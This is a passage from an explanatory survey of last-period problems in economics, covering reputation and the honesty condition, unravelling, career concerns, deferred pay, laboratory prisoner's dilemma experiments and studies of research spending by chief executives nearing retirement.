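# Last-period problems: how experts behave when their reputation no longer matters to them

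## How reputation disciplines an expert, and why it fails at the end

In economics, a last-period problem is the loss of reputational discipline when an agent has little or no future in which to benefit from a good reputation. It arises where people depend on work they cannot judge. A patient rarely knows whether an operation was necessary, and a shareholder rarely knows how thoroughly the auditor checked the accounts. Such clients can rely on the expert's wish for more work, from them or from people they talk to, because news of a bad job would put that work at risk. An expert who is about to retire, leave office or close the business has less to lose. Economists have studied the problem since the 1970s, mostly with the theory of repeated games, which deals with people who interact repeatedly and can respond to each other's past conduct.

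### The condition for honesty

Take a client who pays an adviser in advance. The adviser can do the work properly, or cheat and pocket an extra gain G. The client discovers the cheating afterwards and tells everyone, so an adviser who cheats once loses the good name for good. That name is worth R per period. R is the reputation rent: the extra income or standing per period that a trusted agent earns over an untrusted one. Today's rent is already in the adviser's pocket, so only later rents matter to the choice. The adviser values a payoff one period later at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The horizon n is the number of periods after today in which the adviser can still gain or lose from today's conduct. Honesty pays if

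G ≤ δR + δ²R + … + δⁿR.

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Lester Telser (1980) gave the general form of this rule, which is that a party to a self-enforcing agreement stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of going on. Telser (1987), in a chapter with the same title, stressed that the parties themselves, rather than a court, judge whether a violation has happened, and that the victim's only recourse is to end the relationship. A client who suspects bad advice but could never prove it is in roughly that position.

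Now put in numbers: G = 40, R = 10 and δ = 0.9.

| Periods left after today | Value today of the remaining rents | Better choice when cheating gains 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No end | 90.0 | Honesty |
| 10 | 58.6 | Honesty |
| 6 | 42.2 | Honesty |
| 5 | 36.9 | Cheating |
| 1 | 9.0 | Cheating |
| 0 | 0 | Cheating |

The adviser starts cheating well before the final period, when the number of periods left falls from six to five. With these values of G and R, an adviser whose discount factor is below 0.8 would cheat even if there were no final period, because the endless stream of rents would be worth less than 40.

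The example assumes that the client always discovers cheating, which makes reputation more effective. If clients discover only half of all cheating, the expected loss halves too, and the adviser needs 21 periods ahead instead of six before honesty is more profitable. Other clients also have to hear about the cheating. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game in which strangers meet in pairs and one of them can help the other at a cost smaller than the benefit. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never repay or punish the donor directly. If only the two people involved see what happened, nobody helps, even when the game has no end. If everyone sees it, or the recipient reports it truthfully to everyone, helping can continue if the discount factor is at least the cost divided by the benefit. An expert with many one-off clients is in much the same position,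 because the next client's business depends on how this one fared only if clients gossip.

### Unravelling

The table was calculated as if clients keep paying the rent until the adviser retires. But clients who know the retirement date can do the same calculation and see that the adviser will cheat in the final period and in each of the five before it. Nobody pays extra for honesty they do not expect, so the rent disappears from all six periods. One period earlier, the adviser's future rents were worth 42.2 in the table, but clients will no longer pay any of them. The adviser therefore has no future rent to lose and cheats in that period too. Clients also foresee this, and the same reasoning removes the rent from every earlier period, back to the adviser's first.

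Economists call it unravelling when bad conduct spreads back from a known last period to all earlier ones. A forty-year career unravels as completely as a seven-year one, and better information about past conduct doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that in their game, which has a known last round, the only outcome that survives backward reasoning is that everyone refuses to help in every round, even if everyone sees everything.

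The best-known statement of the puzzle comes from the German game theorist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in twenty towns and faces one possible competitor in each, and the competitors decide in turn whether to enter. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them nothing. In the twentieth town there is no one left to frighten off, so the chain shares. The competitor in the nineteenth town can work that out, so a price war there would frighten no one either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. In theory, then, the chain shares in all twenty towns and earns 40. The common-sense strategy is to start a few price wars early to frighten off the rest. If the chain fought in the first three towns and scared away the other seventeen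 competitors, it would earn 85.

Selten (1974) argued in *The Chain Store Paradox* that well-informed players could not be expected to behave as the theory prescribes, and he did not treat its prescription as advice to chain stores. He thought the explanation would have to come from limits on human rationality. He saw the same difficulty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. The adviser's problem has the same structure, except that the reputation is for honesty rather than toughness.

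In 1981 Rosenthal suggested keeping the backward reasoning but having players attach probabilities to what others will do later, as they would in any other decision, instead of treating it as certain. With twenty periods left, the rents are worth about 79 if clients keep paying them, so an adviser who gives slightly better than even odds that they will has reason to stay honest. With six periods left, the adviser would have to be about 95 percent sure. A little doubt about how others reason can therefore keep an adviser honest early in a long career but do almost nothing in the last few years. Other replies, which Trockel (1986) places in a wider debate about when a threat is credible, let competitors doubt what type of player the chain is. Kamiński (2017) writes that the paradox and similar games, together with experiments, greatly reduced the appeal of backward induction in some games.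 The first step of the argument, about the last period itself, survives the criticism because nobody needs to guess at anyone's later reasoning to see that a retiring adviser has no more rents to lose.

### Career concerns

The adviser's reputation in this example is either intact or gone, but for many professionals it changes a little with each result. Career concerns are the incentive to work well now because future employers or voters will infer ability from present results. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that this incentive would often be enough to discipline managers without an explicit bonus contract, because the labour market would lower the pay of those who performed badly. He did not formally model the manager's choice. Holmström (1999) did so in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, and found that Fama was right under some narrow assumptions but wrong in general.

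In the model, a manager's output each period is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows the talent exactly, and employers see only the output. They pay in advance, and competition drives the wage up to the output they expect. Effort therefore doesn't raise the manager's wage in the current period, but it raises later wages because higher output looks like talent. In equilibrium, employers know how much effort to expect and subtract it when they estimate talent. The manager still has to supply that effort, because any less would look like a lack of talent, a situation Holmström compares to a rat race.

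The return to a unit of effort today is the discounted sum of its effects on all later wages. If the career ends after period T, the return in period t is

δ·k(t+1) + δ²·k(t+2) + … + δ^(T−t)·k(T),

where k(s) is the weight that one earlier result carries in the wage of period s. Holmström's manager never retires, so his sum has no last term, but a retirement date simply cuts it short. Suppose that employers start out knowing as much about the manager's talent as one period's output would tell them. A single result then has weight 1/2 in the second period's wage, 1/3 in the third, and so on. With δ = 0.9 and a career of ten periods, a unit of effort returns 1.35 in the first period, 0.49 in the fifth, 0.09 in the ninth and nothing in the tenth. The efficient figure is 1, because a unit of effort adds one unit of output. This manager works too hard when young and too little from middle age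 on.

Only part of that decline comes from the horizon. Even in an endless career, effort in this version of the model fades towards zero, because employers gradually learn how talented the manager is and new results stop changing their minds. To separate the two causes, Holmström lets talent drift at random, so that employers always have something left to learn. Effort then settles at a steady level. If the random change in talent has half the variance of luck, and δ is still 0.9, the steady return is 0.82. It reaches 1, which is Fama's result, only if the manager does not discount the future. When the career is finite again, the horizon alone lowers the return, to 0.74 with three wages still to come, 0.65 with two, 0.45 with one and zero in the last period. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in this part of the paper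 and found that the results stay qualitatively the same.

Career concerns do not unravel from the last period backwards, as the adviser's incentive to be honest can. Clients pay the adviser for expected honesty, so once they expect none, the rent is gone. Employers in Holmström's model pay for talent as well as effort. They know the manager will slack in the last period, but the manager's talent will still be worth having then, so a good result in the period before still raises the last wage. The model thus predicts a decline concentrated near the end, while the adviser's example predicts either a total collapse or, if clients don't reason all the way back, a switch to dishonesty some way before the end.

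Reputation can also have bad effects. The second half of Holmström's paper deals with investment, where career concerns can lead managers to take different risks than the firm would want. Holmström mentions that firms often see their younger managers as too cautious. An official or executive with no career left to protect may work less but make some decisions more freely and better.

### What can take reputation's place

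The right-hand side of the honesty condition can include things other than rents, and economists have proposed several that could remain when the rents end.

An uncertain end date is the simplest. Telser's rule uses an expected value, so it can account for an end that nobody can foresee. Suppose the adviser's business has a 10 percent chance of ending after each period. The adviser then weights the next period by 0.9 for impatience and again by 0.9 for the chance of still being in business, or 0.81 in all. The future rents are worth 42.6, which makes honesty slightly more profitable than cheating. On average this adviser has nine more periods. With a known horizon of nine periods, the rents would be worth more, at 55.1, but honesty would unravel because everybody would know which period was the last. An uncertain horizon avoids this because nobody can identify the last period in advance.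 If the chance of ending rises above about 11 percent per period, however, the adviser cheats.

Who knows the end date matters as much as whether anyone knows it. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) studies two partners who each choose, every period, whether to do burdensome work for the other's benefit. Each partner privately knows when she will leave, and the partnership ends with the first departure. If the two dates are independent, cooperation can last until the final period, when only the partner who is leaving shirks. She doesn't shirk a period sooner because she believes that her partner probably has longer to go and still expects cooperation, and she wants to benefit from that expectation for one more period. Cooperation requires exactly as much patience as it would if neither partner knew her own date. If both know both dates, cooperation is impossible from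 the start.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in the intermediate case, where one event, such as the loss of a big client, is likely to make both partners leave at the same time. Each then suspects that her last period is also the other's, and backward reasoning returns. The simple strategy of cooperating until someone shirks now works only if the probability of a shared exit date is low enough, for example below one half when the benefit of work is three times its cost. Salmi shows that partners who randomise as the end approaches can still cooperate for most of a long relationship, as long as a shared exit date is not certain. These strategies are delicate, and real partners seem unlikely to compute them. She also makes a more practical suggestion, that an organisation facing upheaval may do better to tell its staff privately than to announce it.

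Retirement ages and term limits are public, however, and the older proposal for those cases is deferred pay. People receive pensions, bonuses or shares after the work is done, and lose some or all of them if it proves bad. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, considered officials who could take bribes. In a two-period version of their model, the government sets each period's wage high enough that an official would rather keep the job than take the bribe and risk detection. It recovers the cost of these wages by charging officials an entrance fee.

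Suppose that in the adviser's last period, the client withholds a payment D if cheating comes to light, which happens with probability p. The adviser has no financial reason to cheat when the expected loss, pD, is at least the gain from cheating, G. If G = 40 and detection is certain, D must be at least 40. If only one case in five comes to light, D must be at least 200. Deferred pay doesn't require a future relationship, but someone must be able to discover the cheating and withhold the money after the expert has gone. It therefore can't penalize cheating whose harm surfaces ten years after the expert has cashed in the pension.

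Edward Lazear extended the idea to ordinary employment. In his account, firms pay workers less than they produce when young and more than they produce when old, so workers dismissed for shirking lose the well-paid years. *Severance Pay, Pensions, and Efficient Mobility* (Lazear 1982) restates this account and credits it in part to Becker and Stigler. Workers who earn more than they produce will not want to leave at the efficient time, so the firm needs a fixed retirement age, which gives everyone a known last period. Something payable after that date, such as a pension the firm can cut, has to deter shirking in that period.

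Akerlof and Katz (1988), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, describe the money a worker would forfeit as a trust fund. They show that rising pay is not a perfect substitute for a bond posted on the first day, because a new recruit has not yet built up anything to lose. Deferred pay therefore disciplines workers better at the end of a career than at the beginning, so it complements career concerns, which are strongest at the beginning. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply similar ideas to police officers, whose employers would have a great deal to withhold.

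Colleagues can also have something at stake. Jacques Crémer, in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986), pointed out that an institution can outlive all its members. Every member has a last period, but new members keep arriving, so the institution itself has none. Younger members work because they expect the next generation to do the same for them later, and they would lose that if cooperation broke down. The oldest members may still shirk, but the arrangement keeps shirking from spreading to everyone else.

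Colleagues can supply discipline that the adviser in the example lacks. In a partnership of ten, suppose that one partner retires each year, each earns a rent of 10 a year from the firm's name, and a scandal would destroy that name. The partner in the final year would gain 40 from cheating and lose nothing, but the other nine, with between one and nine years to go, would together lose about 314. They therefore have a strong reason to check the retiring partner's work, but their checks can replace that partner's concern for reputation only as far as they are able to judge the work. An adviser who works alone has no such colleagues, although an owner who hopes to sell the business has a similar reason to protect its name.

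That leaves motives that do not depend on being watched, such as conscience, professional pride or concern for the client. In *Why Be Honest If Honesty Doesn't Pay*, Bhide and Stevenson (1990) expected to make the economic case for trust but came to think it was weak, because the gains from breaking one's word are often immediate while the benefits of keeping it are hard to see. In their view, business people keep their word because they want to. The honesty condition adds the strength of this motive, H, to the adviser's future rents. When those rents reach zero, the adviser stays honest only if H is at least G. If clients know that H is large enough, they go on paying the rent to the end, which prevents honesty from unravelling in earlier periods too. But clients cannot observe H directly, and an adviser without a conscience has good reason to imitate one who has it until the final period.

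### Incentive effects and selection effects

That last possibility makes the evidence hard to interpret, because differences between experts near the end of their careers and those in mid-career come from two sources. The incentive effect is the change in an expert's conduct caused by a change in their horizon. The selection effect is the difference in conduct that arises because the experts who reach the last period are not a random sample of those who started.

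Suppose that 100 advisers begin work and 60 of them never cheat. The other 40, the opportunists, cheat on 10 percent of their jobs while they have a long future and on 30 percent in their last period. At first, the group cheats on 4 percent of its jobs. Over the years clients catch and drop 30 of the opportunists, so 70 advisers reach the last period, 10 of them opportunists, and the group then cheats on 4.3 percent of its jobs. A researcher who compared the two averages would conclude that the last period hardly matters, although every remaining opportunist had tripled his rate of cheating.

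Selection can also work the other way, so that a comparison finds bad conduct near the end that the end did not cause. Firms about to close have often done poor work already, and some people retire early because a scandal is about to break. Following the same person over time removes these differences between people, but not the effects of age, experience or, as in Holmström's model, an employer who has nothing left to learn about that person. Cleaner studies use an end date that conduct could not have influenced, such as a legal age limit or a cap on terms, and compare people who face it with people in the same job at the same stage who do not. Even a cap on terms leaves some selection, because an official has to win re-election to reach a final term.

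The distinction matters for choosing remedies as well as for measurement. If the incentive effect is large, a forfeitable pension or an uncertain end date should help. If most of the difference comes from selection, changing the terms of the last period will achieve little, and it would be better to improve how clients, employers and voters choose whom to keep.

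## People in games with an announced last round

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect. A common version pays these points in each round:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3 for A, 3 for B | 0 for A, 5 for B |
| A defects | 5 for A, 0 for B | 1 for A, 1 for B |

Defecting earns a player more points in the current round, whatever the other player does. But two players who cooperate for ten rounds earn 30 points each, while two who defect throughout earn 10. If both know that the tenth round is the last, the unravelling argument implies that they will defect in every round and earn 10. The first people to play the game in an experiment, in 1950, were two economists, and they cooperated more than the theory predicts, as most subjects have since.

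Laboratory games have an advantage over studies of real careers because the experimenter decides when the game ends. Every subject reaches the last round and no subject can bring it forward, so there is no selection effect. Subjects can also play the whole game many times with new partners, whereas an expert usually retires once. The games are less realistic, however, because the stakes are small and each player can see exactly what the other did, which a patient or shareholder cannot.

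### What experience teaches

Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 on subjects who played 25 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds, each with a new partner. By the last five games, nearly all pairs cooperated until one player defected, and then both defected to the end. The average round in which subjects intended to defect first fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. They seemed to be learning to reason backwards, one round at a time. These figures come from a 2017 review, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, who warn that the averages rest partly on subjects' written comments and on a group that changed from game to game.

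Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, seemed to find the opposite. Their subjects played 20 games of ten rounds each. Between the first game and the last, cooperation in round one rose from 36 to 86 percent, and the average first defection moved from round 1.5 to round 5.5. Cooperation in the last round fell from 14 percent to zero.

To explain the contradiction, Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which students at New York University played 20 or 30 games with changing partners. Each game had four or eight rounds. In every round, mutual cooperation paid each player 51 and mutual defection paid 39. Defecting against a cooperator paid 87 in the high-temptation games and left the cooperator with 5. In the low-temptation games, it paid 63 and left the cooperator with 22. The table compares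 the first 15 games with the later ones.

| Game | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in last round | Average round of first defection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High temptation, 4 rounds | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% | 1.5 → 1.3 |
| High temptation, 8 rounds | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| Low temptation, 4 rounds | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% | 1.9 → 1.7 |
| Low temptation, 8 rounds | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% | 5.3 → 5.3 |

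The end-game effect, the fall in cooperation as a known end approaches, appears in all four games. In earlier rounds, two kinds of learning move the averages in opposite directions. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a threshold strategy, which means cooperating up to a chosen round, as long as the partner does too, and defecting from then on. This removes haphazard early defections, so the average first defection comes later. But players also move their thresholds to earlier rounds, because the best reply to a partner who will defect in round seven is to defect in round six. In the eight-round, low-temptation games, among pairs who got past round one, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

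Cooperation does unravel, but slowly. In the eight-round games, it dropped sharply after round six at first and after round four or five later on. The researchers fitted a learning model to each subject and used it to simulate a thousand games. In the simulation with low temptation and eight rounds, more than 80 percent still cooperated in round one, but only 20 percent did in round four, 9 percent in round five and 1 percent in round eight. In the other three versions of the game, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

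It isn't obvious which of these stages a retiring expert resembles. The expert has never retired before, and so may act like someone playing a first game. In the earlier experiments with eight or ten rounds, between 14 and 37 percent of subjects cooperated in the last round of their first game, considerably more than experienced subjects usually did. But an expert may have watched many colleagues retire.

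Longer games produce more cooperation. Embrey and colleagues suggest this is because extra rounds increase what cooperation can earn, while a cautious cooperator still risks only one bad round. This is simpler than the explanation researchers had often given, that players find it difficult to reason backwards through many rounds. Suppose players consider only two strategies, always defecting and "grim trigger", which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. With the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0 and ten rounds, two grim-trigger players earn 30 each. Always defecting earns 14 against grim trigger and 10 against another defector, while grim trigger earns 9 against a defector. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if the chance that the partner also uses it is above 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. With four rounds, the chance must be above 20 percent.

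The new experiment tested this by setting the payoffs so that the four-round, low-temptation game and the eight-round, high-temptation game both required a chance of 41 percent. The two games had statistically indistinguishable rates of cooperation in round one, although one was twice as long. A long horizon seems to help mainly because it offers more to gain, much as in the adviser's honesty condition.

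### A small chance of a committed cooperator

Perfectly selfish players who reason all the way back can also have grounds to cooperate, if one of them has a small doubt about the other. In Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players are called Row and Column. Column thinks there is a small probability q that Row can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Otherwise Row is selfish, as Column is. With the payoffs in the first table, the argument goes like this:

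1. If Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Column knows that Row is selfish. The unravelling argument then applies to the rest of the game, and both earn 1 point a round.
2. With n rounds left, Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. Against a true tit-for-tat player, this earns 2 points a round more than mutual defection. Against a selfish Row, it costs at most 1 point, in the round when Row defects. Column's expected gain is therefore at least 2qn − 1, which is large if enough rounds remain, however small q is.
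3. A selfish Row can share in this gain by imitating tit-for-tat, because an imitator never ends up more than 5 points behind Column.
4. A selfish Row who defects gets at most 4 points more than mutual defection would pay, and gets them only once. Even on the most pessimistic assumptions, imitation is better if more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain.
5. Column therefore expects cooperation from either kind of Row until late in the game, and has reason to cooperate too.

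If q is one in ten, a selfish Row is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain. In any equilibrium that can't be replaced by one better for both players, nobody defects before the last 63 rounds, whether the game has a hundred rounds or ten thousand. The paper describes its bounds as loose, so cooperation could last much longer. It doesn't work out play near the end, which is very complicated. The guarantee doesn't cover a ten-round laboratory game, but the calculation with 1 in 17 shows why a small chance of a cooperative partner can matter there too.

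Even less doubt can sustain cooperation. Column may know that Row is selfish, but as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows, Row has a reason to keep pretending otherwise and Column has a reason to play along. A client who knows that an adviser is selfish might likewise get several more years of good work by keeping quiet. The result depends on the kind of doubt, however. If the suspicion is only that the other player enjoys mutual cooperation, both players must have it, and even then cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

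Andreoni and Miller tested the theory by changing the chance that a subject's partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat. Cooperation was highest when that chance was 50 percent and lowest when subjects met a new partner in every round and so could not build a reputation. When the chance was only 0.1 percent, subjects cooperated about as much as in the ordinary repeated game. Andreoni and Miller took the results as strong support for the theory, but also saw signs of "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that people bring to the laboratory.

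People who keep cooperating even at their own expense may stop cooperation from unravelling altogether. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games online over twenty consecutive weekdays. The first defection moved earlier for several days, as in shorter experiments, but its timing settled after about a week. Around 40 percent of the players were "resilient cooperators", who did not start defecting earlier even when this cost them a lot. A learning model fitted to the results predicts that a large enough minority of such players can sustain cooperation permanently among a selfish majority.

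Embrey and colleagues are less hopeful. When they removed the most cooperative subjects from their simulations, unravelling sped up only a little, and cooperation was still declining after a thousand games. But they extrapolated from at most 30 games per person, whereas Mao and colleagues observed hundreds. Mao's direct observations deserve more weight on long-run behaviour, though they come from a single group of players.

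### Cooperating with nothing to gain

A fall in cooperation in the last round has at least two possible explanations. Some players may have cooperated only for the sake of later rounds. Others may be willing to return a favour even at the end but expect their partner to defect. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, found a way to tell these explanations apart.

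In an experiment at Tilburg University, one player in each pair moved first and the other responded. Mutual cooperation paid 22 points, mutual defection 15, defecting against a cooperator 33 and cooperating with a defector 10. After each round, there was a 60 percent chance of another. That is just below the 61 percent at which wholly selfish players could sustain cooperation, so the game offered the same incentives as one with a fixed end. Before learning whether a round was the last, first movers stated what they would do in either case. Second movers stated how they would respond to cooperation and to defection in each case. Their last-round response to cooperation is the revealing one, because they don't have to guess what their partner will do and cannot gain from a good reputation, so cooperating means giving up 11 points.

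| Second mover's strategy | Before the last round | In the last round | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional defection | Always defects | Always defects | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copies the first mover | Always defects | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copies the first mover | Copies the first mover | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Always cooperates | Always cooperates | Under 5% |
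| Other | Various | Various | 13% |

Reputation builders accounted for 57 percent of all cooperation by second movers, unconditional cooperators for 17 percent and strong reciprocators for 14 percent. If the first mover cooperated, second movers also cooperated 48 percent of the time before the last round and 21 percent of the time in it. For both roles together, cooperation fell from 48 to 15 percent. The same people made both choices at the same moment, so selection, age and tiredness cannot explain this large difference, which is an effect of incentives. First movers seem to have expected it, since their most common strategy was to cooperate in every round except the last.

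Most second movers kept the same kind of strategy. Of those whose strategy ruled out cooperation in the last round, 89 percent chose that kind again the next time, and of those willing to cooperate to the end, 75 percent stayed willing. Reputation building earned 48.0 points on average, about the same as the 48.1 earned by the 44 percent who always defected.

The method doesn't seem to have distorted these choices, because two control groups who made decisions in a more ordinary way cooperated at similar rates. But the main treatment had only 30 second movers, so the 6 percent who were strong reciprocators amount to about two people. Each pair also played only one game, which lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and Reuben and Suetens think more practice might have raised the strategic share. Their results are better evidence that most cooperation was strategic than of exactly how many people still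 cooperate when their reputation no longer matters.

### When nobody knows which round is the last

In theory, uncertainty about when a game will end can make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. Experiments support the direction of the effect. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* (2002), some games ended at random and others had a fixed length. In the published version of that study, subjects cooperated much more in the first round when the end was random than in fixed games of the same expected length. However, Dal Bó and Fréchette report in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that even experienced subjects often fail to cooperate when the rules would allow them to sustain it.

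Some people also try to guess when a game will end. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022) had 100 students and 149 online workers play 24 games against a computer. The players knew that the computer always used grim trigger, and they knew the chance of another round, which was fixed within each game at a value from 10 to 70 percent. With the payoffs used, the best policy was to cooperate in every round if that chance was above 50 percent and to defect in every round if it was below. A player who had reason to cooperate at the start therefore had no reason to stop in a later round.

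Only two students and one online worker followed this policy perfectly. Many others cooperated at first and then defected, trying to time their defection to the last round so they could collect the higher payoff before the computer could retaliate. The researchers call this "sniping". Among students, sniping rose from 10 percent of games in the first half of the session to 14 percent in the second, and among online workers from 8 to 12 percent. Allowing for other factors, students were about 19 percentage points less likely to cooperate in round four than in round one. Among online workers, cooperation clearly dropped only in round five. In both groups, cooperation declined more steeply among people who did well on a test of reflective reasoning, although their scores didn't predict how often they sniped.

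The guessing is inferred from the pattern of play, and some of these defections may have come from boredom or curiosity. Still, practice made them more common, while it made clear mistakes, such as cooperating after already provoking the computer, rarer. Luck may also have encouraged the guessers. About 17 percent of students and 15 percent of online workers didn't always follow the best policy but earned at least as much as it would have paid.

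Experts often have good grounds for guessing when their work will end. The chance of retiring usually rises with age, and an expert may know about an illness, a job offer or a failing business long before any client does. The game at Tilburg also had a random end, but that did little to support cooperation in the last round when players could base their choice on whether the round was the last.

In the earlier example, the adviser only just stayed honest when the business had a 10 percent chance of ending after each period. Suppose the adviser privately comes to think that the chance is 30 percent this year, and 10 percent again in later years if the business survives. The future rents are then worth only about 33, so the adviser gains more by cheating, which yields 40. Cheating also gains more at any private estimate above roughly 16 percent for the current year, even though the adviser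 would still expect to be in business next year.

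## Chief executives approaching retirement

Chief executives near retirement have far more at stake than laboratory subjects, and they often know their departure date well in advance. Most researchers looking for bad conduct in executives' last years have studied a single measure, the firm's spending on research and development (R&D), and have disagreed about it since the early 1990s.

### Why research spending is the usual test

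American accounting rules make firms subtract R&D from profit in the year they spend the money. Du and Lin (2011) explain in *CEO Turnover, Equity-Based Compensation And Firm's Investment Decisions* that this is because the future benefits are too uncertain to count as an asset. Firms subtract the cost of a machine gradually, over its working life. Cancelling a $10 million research project therefore raises this year's profit by $10 million, while cancelling a $10 million machine with a ten-year life raises it by about $1 million. Firms also subtract advertising at once, but its benefits come sooner. Du and Lin cite a 1985 estimate that advertising has a life of one to five years and R&D a life of five to ten.

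Suppose the research project would add $4 million to profit in each of the next five years. Cancelling it saves the firm $10 million this year but costs it $20 million over those five years. The chief executive receives 1 percent of profit as a bonus, so cancelling adds $100,000 to this year's bonus and takes $40,000 from each later one. An executive with three years left after this one would lose $120,000 and so keeps the project, but one with only two years left would lose $80,000 and so cancels it. If the project took three years to start earning, an executive with as many as five years left would gain by cancelling it.

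Owning shares can remove the executive's incentive to cancel or strengthen it, depending on when the executive can sell and what investors have worked out by then. Suppose the executive also holds 1 percent of the firm. If investors understand that the firm has lost $10 million on balance, the holding loses $100,000, which offsets the bonus even in the final year. But if investors notice only the higher profit, the share price rises, and an executive who can sell quickly gains from the shares as well as the bonus.

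### The dispute over final-year cuts

*Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991) started the argument. It found that chief executives in industries with a lot of continuing research spent less on R&D during their final years in office. The cuts were smaller where the executive owned more stock. The study found no evidence that the cuts were associated with poor firm performance, or with lower spending on investments that firms write off over many years. The result on long-term investment fits rather well with the explanation that executives cut R&D to raise reported profit. An executive who had run out of good projects or energy would probably buy fewer machines too, whereas one who wanted to raise this year's profit would cut R&D and keep buying machines.

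A year later, Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, looked for the same pattern and found that spending on R&D and advertising tended to be largest in a chief executive's last years. They called the finding surprising. They had reason to expect cuts, because they had also shown that executives typically have little time left in the job compared with how long investments take to pay off, that bonuses tied to accounting profit are an important part of their pay, and that executives respond to such bonuses in predictable ways. The finding doesn't rule out a horizon effect, since spending might have grown even faster under someone with longer to go, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that outgoing executives generally slash research.

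Firms in difficulty spend less on research and also change their chief executives, so Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover*, asked whether trouble at the firm might explain both the cuts and the departure. According to Du and Lin, Murphy and Zimmerman used departures recorded in the *Forbes* pay surveys from 1971 to 1989. They found that R&D fell in the successor's first four years, but not in the outgoing executive's last full year or the handover year. Once they allowed for the firm's performance and its influence on departures, the handover year had no significant link with R&D, advertising or capital spending.

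Murphy and Zimmerman also split the firms by performance. A horizon effect should be clearest in routine retirements, which give the executive the most warning. Instead, R&D and advertising fell at firms that were performing badly and stayed about the same at firms that were performing well. If Murphy and Zimmerman are right, much of the apparent last-period problem is a selection effect. This contradicts Dechow and Sloan's finding that the cuts were not linked to poor performance. The samples may partly explain the difference, because Dechow and Sloan chose industries that spend enough on research to make it worth cutting.

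Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, made the more damaging criticism that the earlier studies' results depended on their design. Evidence of R&D cuts came mostly from comparing different executives, older with younger or long-serving with new. When he followed the same executives over time, using a broad sample from the S&P 1500 index of American companies, he found no cuts. One reason, explained in Lammertink's *The CEO career horizon problem* (2022), is that firms that do a lot of research tend to hire chief executives with longer careers ahead of them. Comparing a 63-year-old with a 48-year-old therefore partly means comparing, say, a steel company with a software company.

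In a master's thesis, Lammertink applied several designs to the same data on 290 large American firms between 2010 and 2020. The results moved further from the conventional view as the comparison came closer to following one executive at one firm. In the strictest design the relationship reversed, and executives spent more on research as their horizon shortened. A single master's thesis is limited evidence, but the way its results vary with the design supports Cazier's main point.

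British evidence also shows no general cut in R&D. Conyon and Florou (2006), in *The Pattern of Investment Surrounding CEO Retirements*, studied the 460 largest listed companies from 1990 to 1998 and found no change in R&D or capital spending when chief executives were about to retire. Kabir, Li and Veld-Merkoulova (2018), in *Do managers act opportunistically towards the end of their career?*, found no average cut in R&D either, but did find one in a particular group of chief executives, described below.

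Following the same executive over time makes it hard to separate the effect of approaching retirement from the effect of spending longer in the job. *CEO Investment Cycles*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that annual investment, measured against a firm's existing capital, is about 6 percentage points lower in a chief executive's first three years than later on, a large difference given the median rate of 24 percent. If R&D also tends to rise with time in the job, that rise could hide a modest decline before retirement. Cazier's result is therefore good evidence against a large decline, but weaker evidence against a small one.

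### Could the cuts protect shareholders?

Ramanan and Gong, in *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, accept that research spending falls before retirement but dispute who benefits. Anyone can read a firm's R&D total in its accounts, they point out, so it seems an odd place for an executive to hide self-serving behaviour. In their model the hidden behaviour is in what the executive tells investors:

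1. A firm starts a research project that will bring in revenue only after the present chief executive has gone.
2. The executive can find out privately, at some cost in time and effort, how promising the project is.
3. A retiring executive announces good news, keeps quiet about bad news, and sells shares before the truth comes out.
4. The successor, who doesn't know about the bad news, puts the wrong amount of work into the project. The bigger the project, the more this mistake costs.
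5. A smaller research budget in the retiring executive's final period therefore limits the damage.

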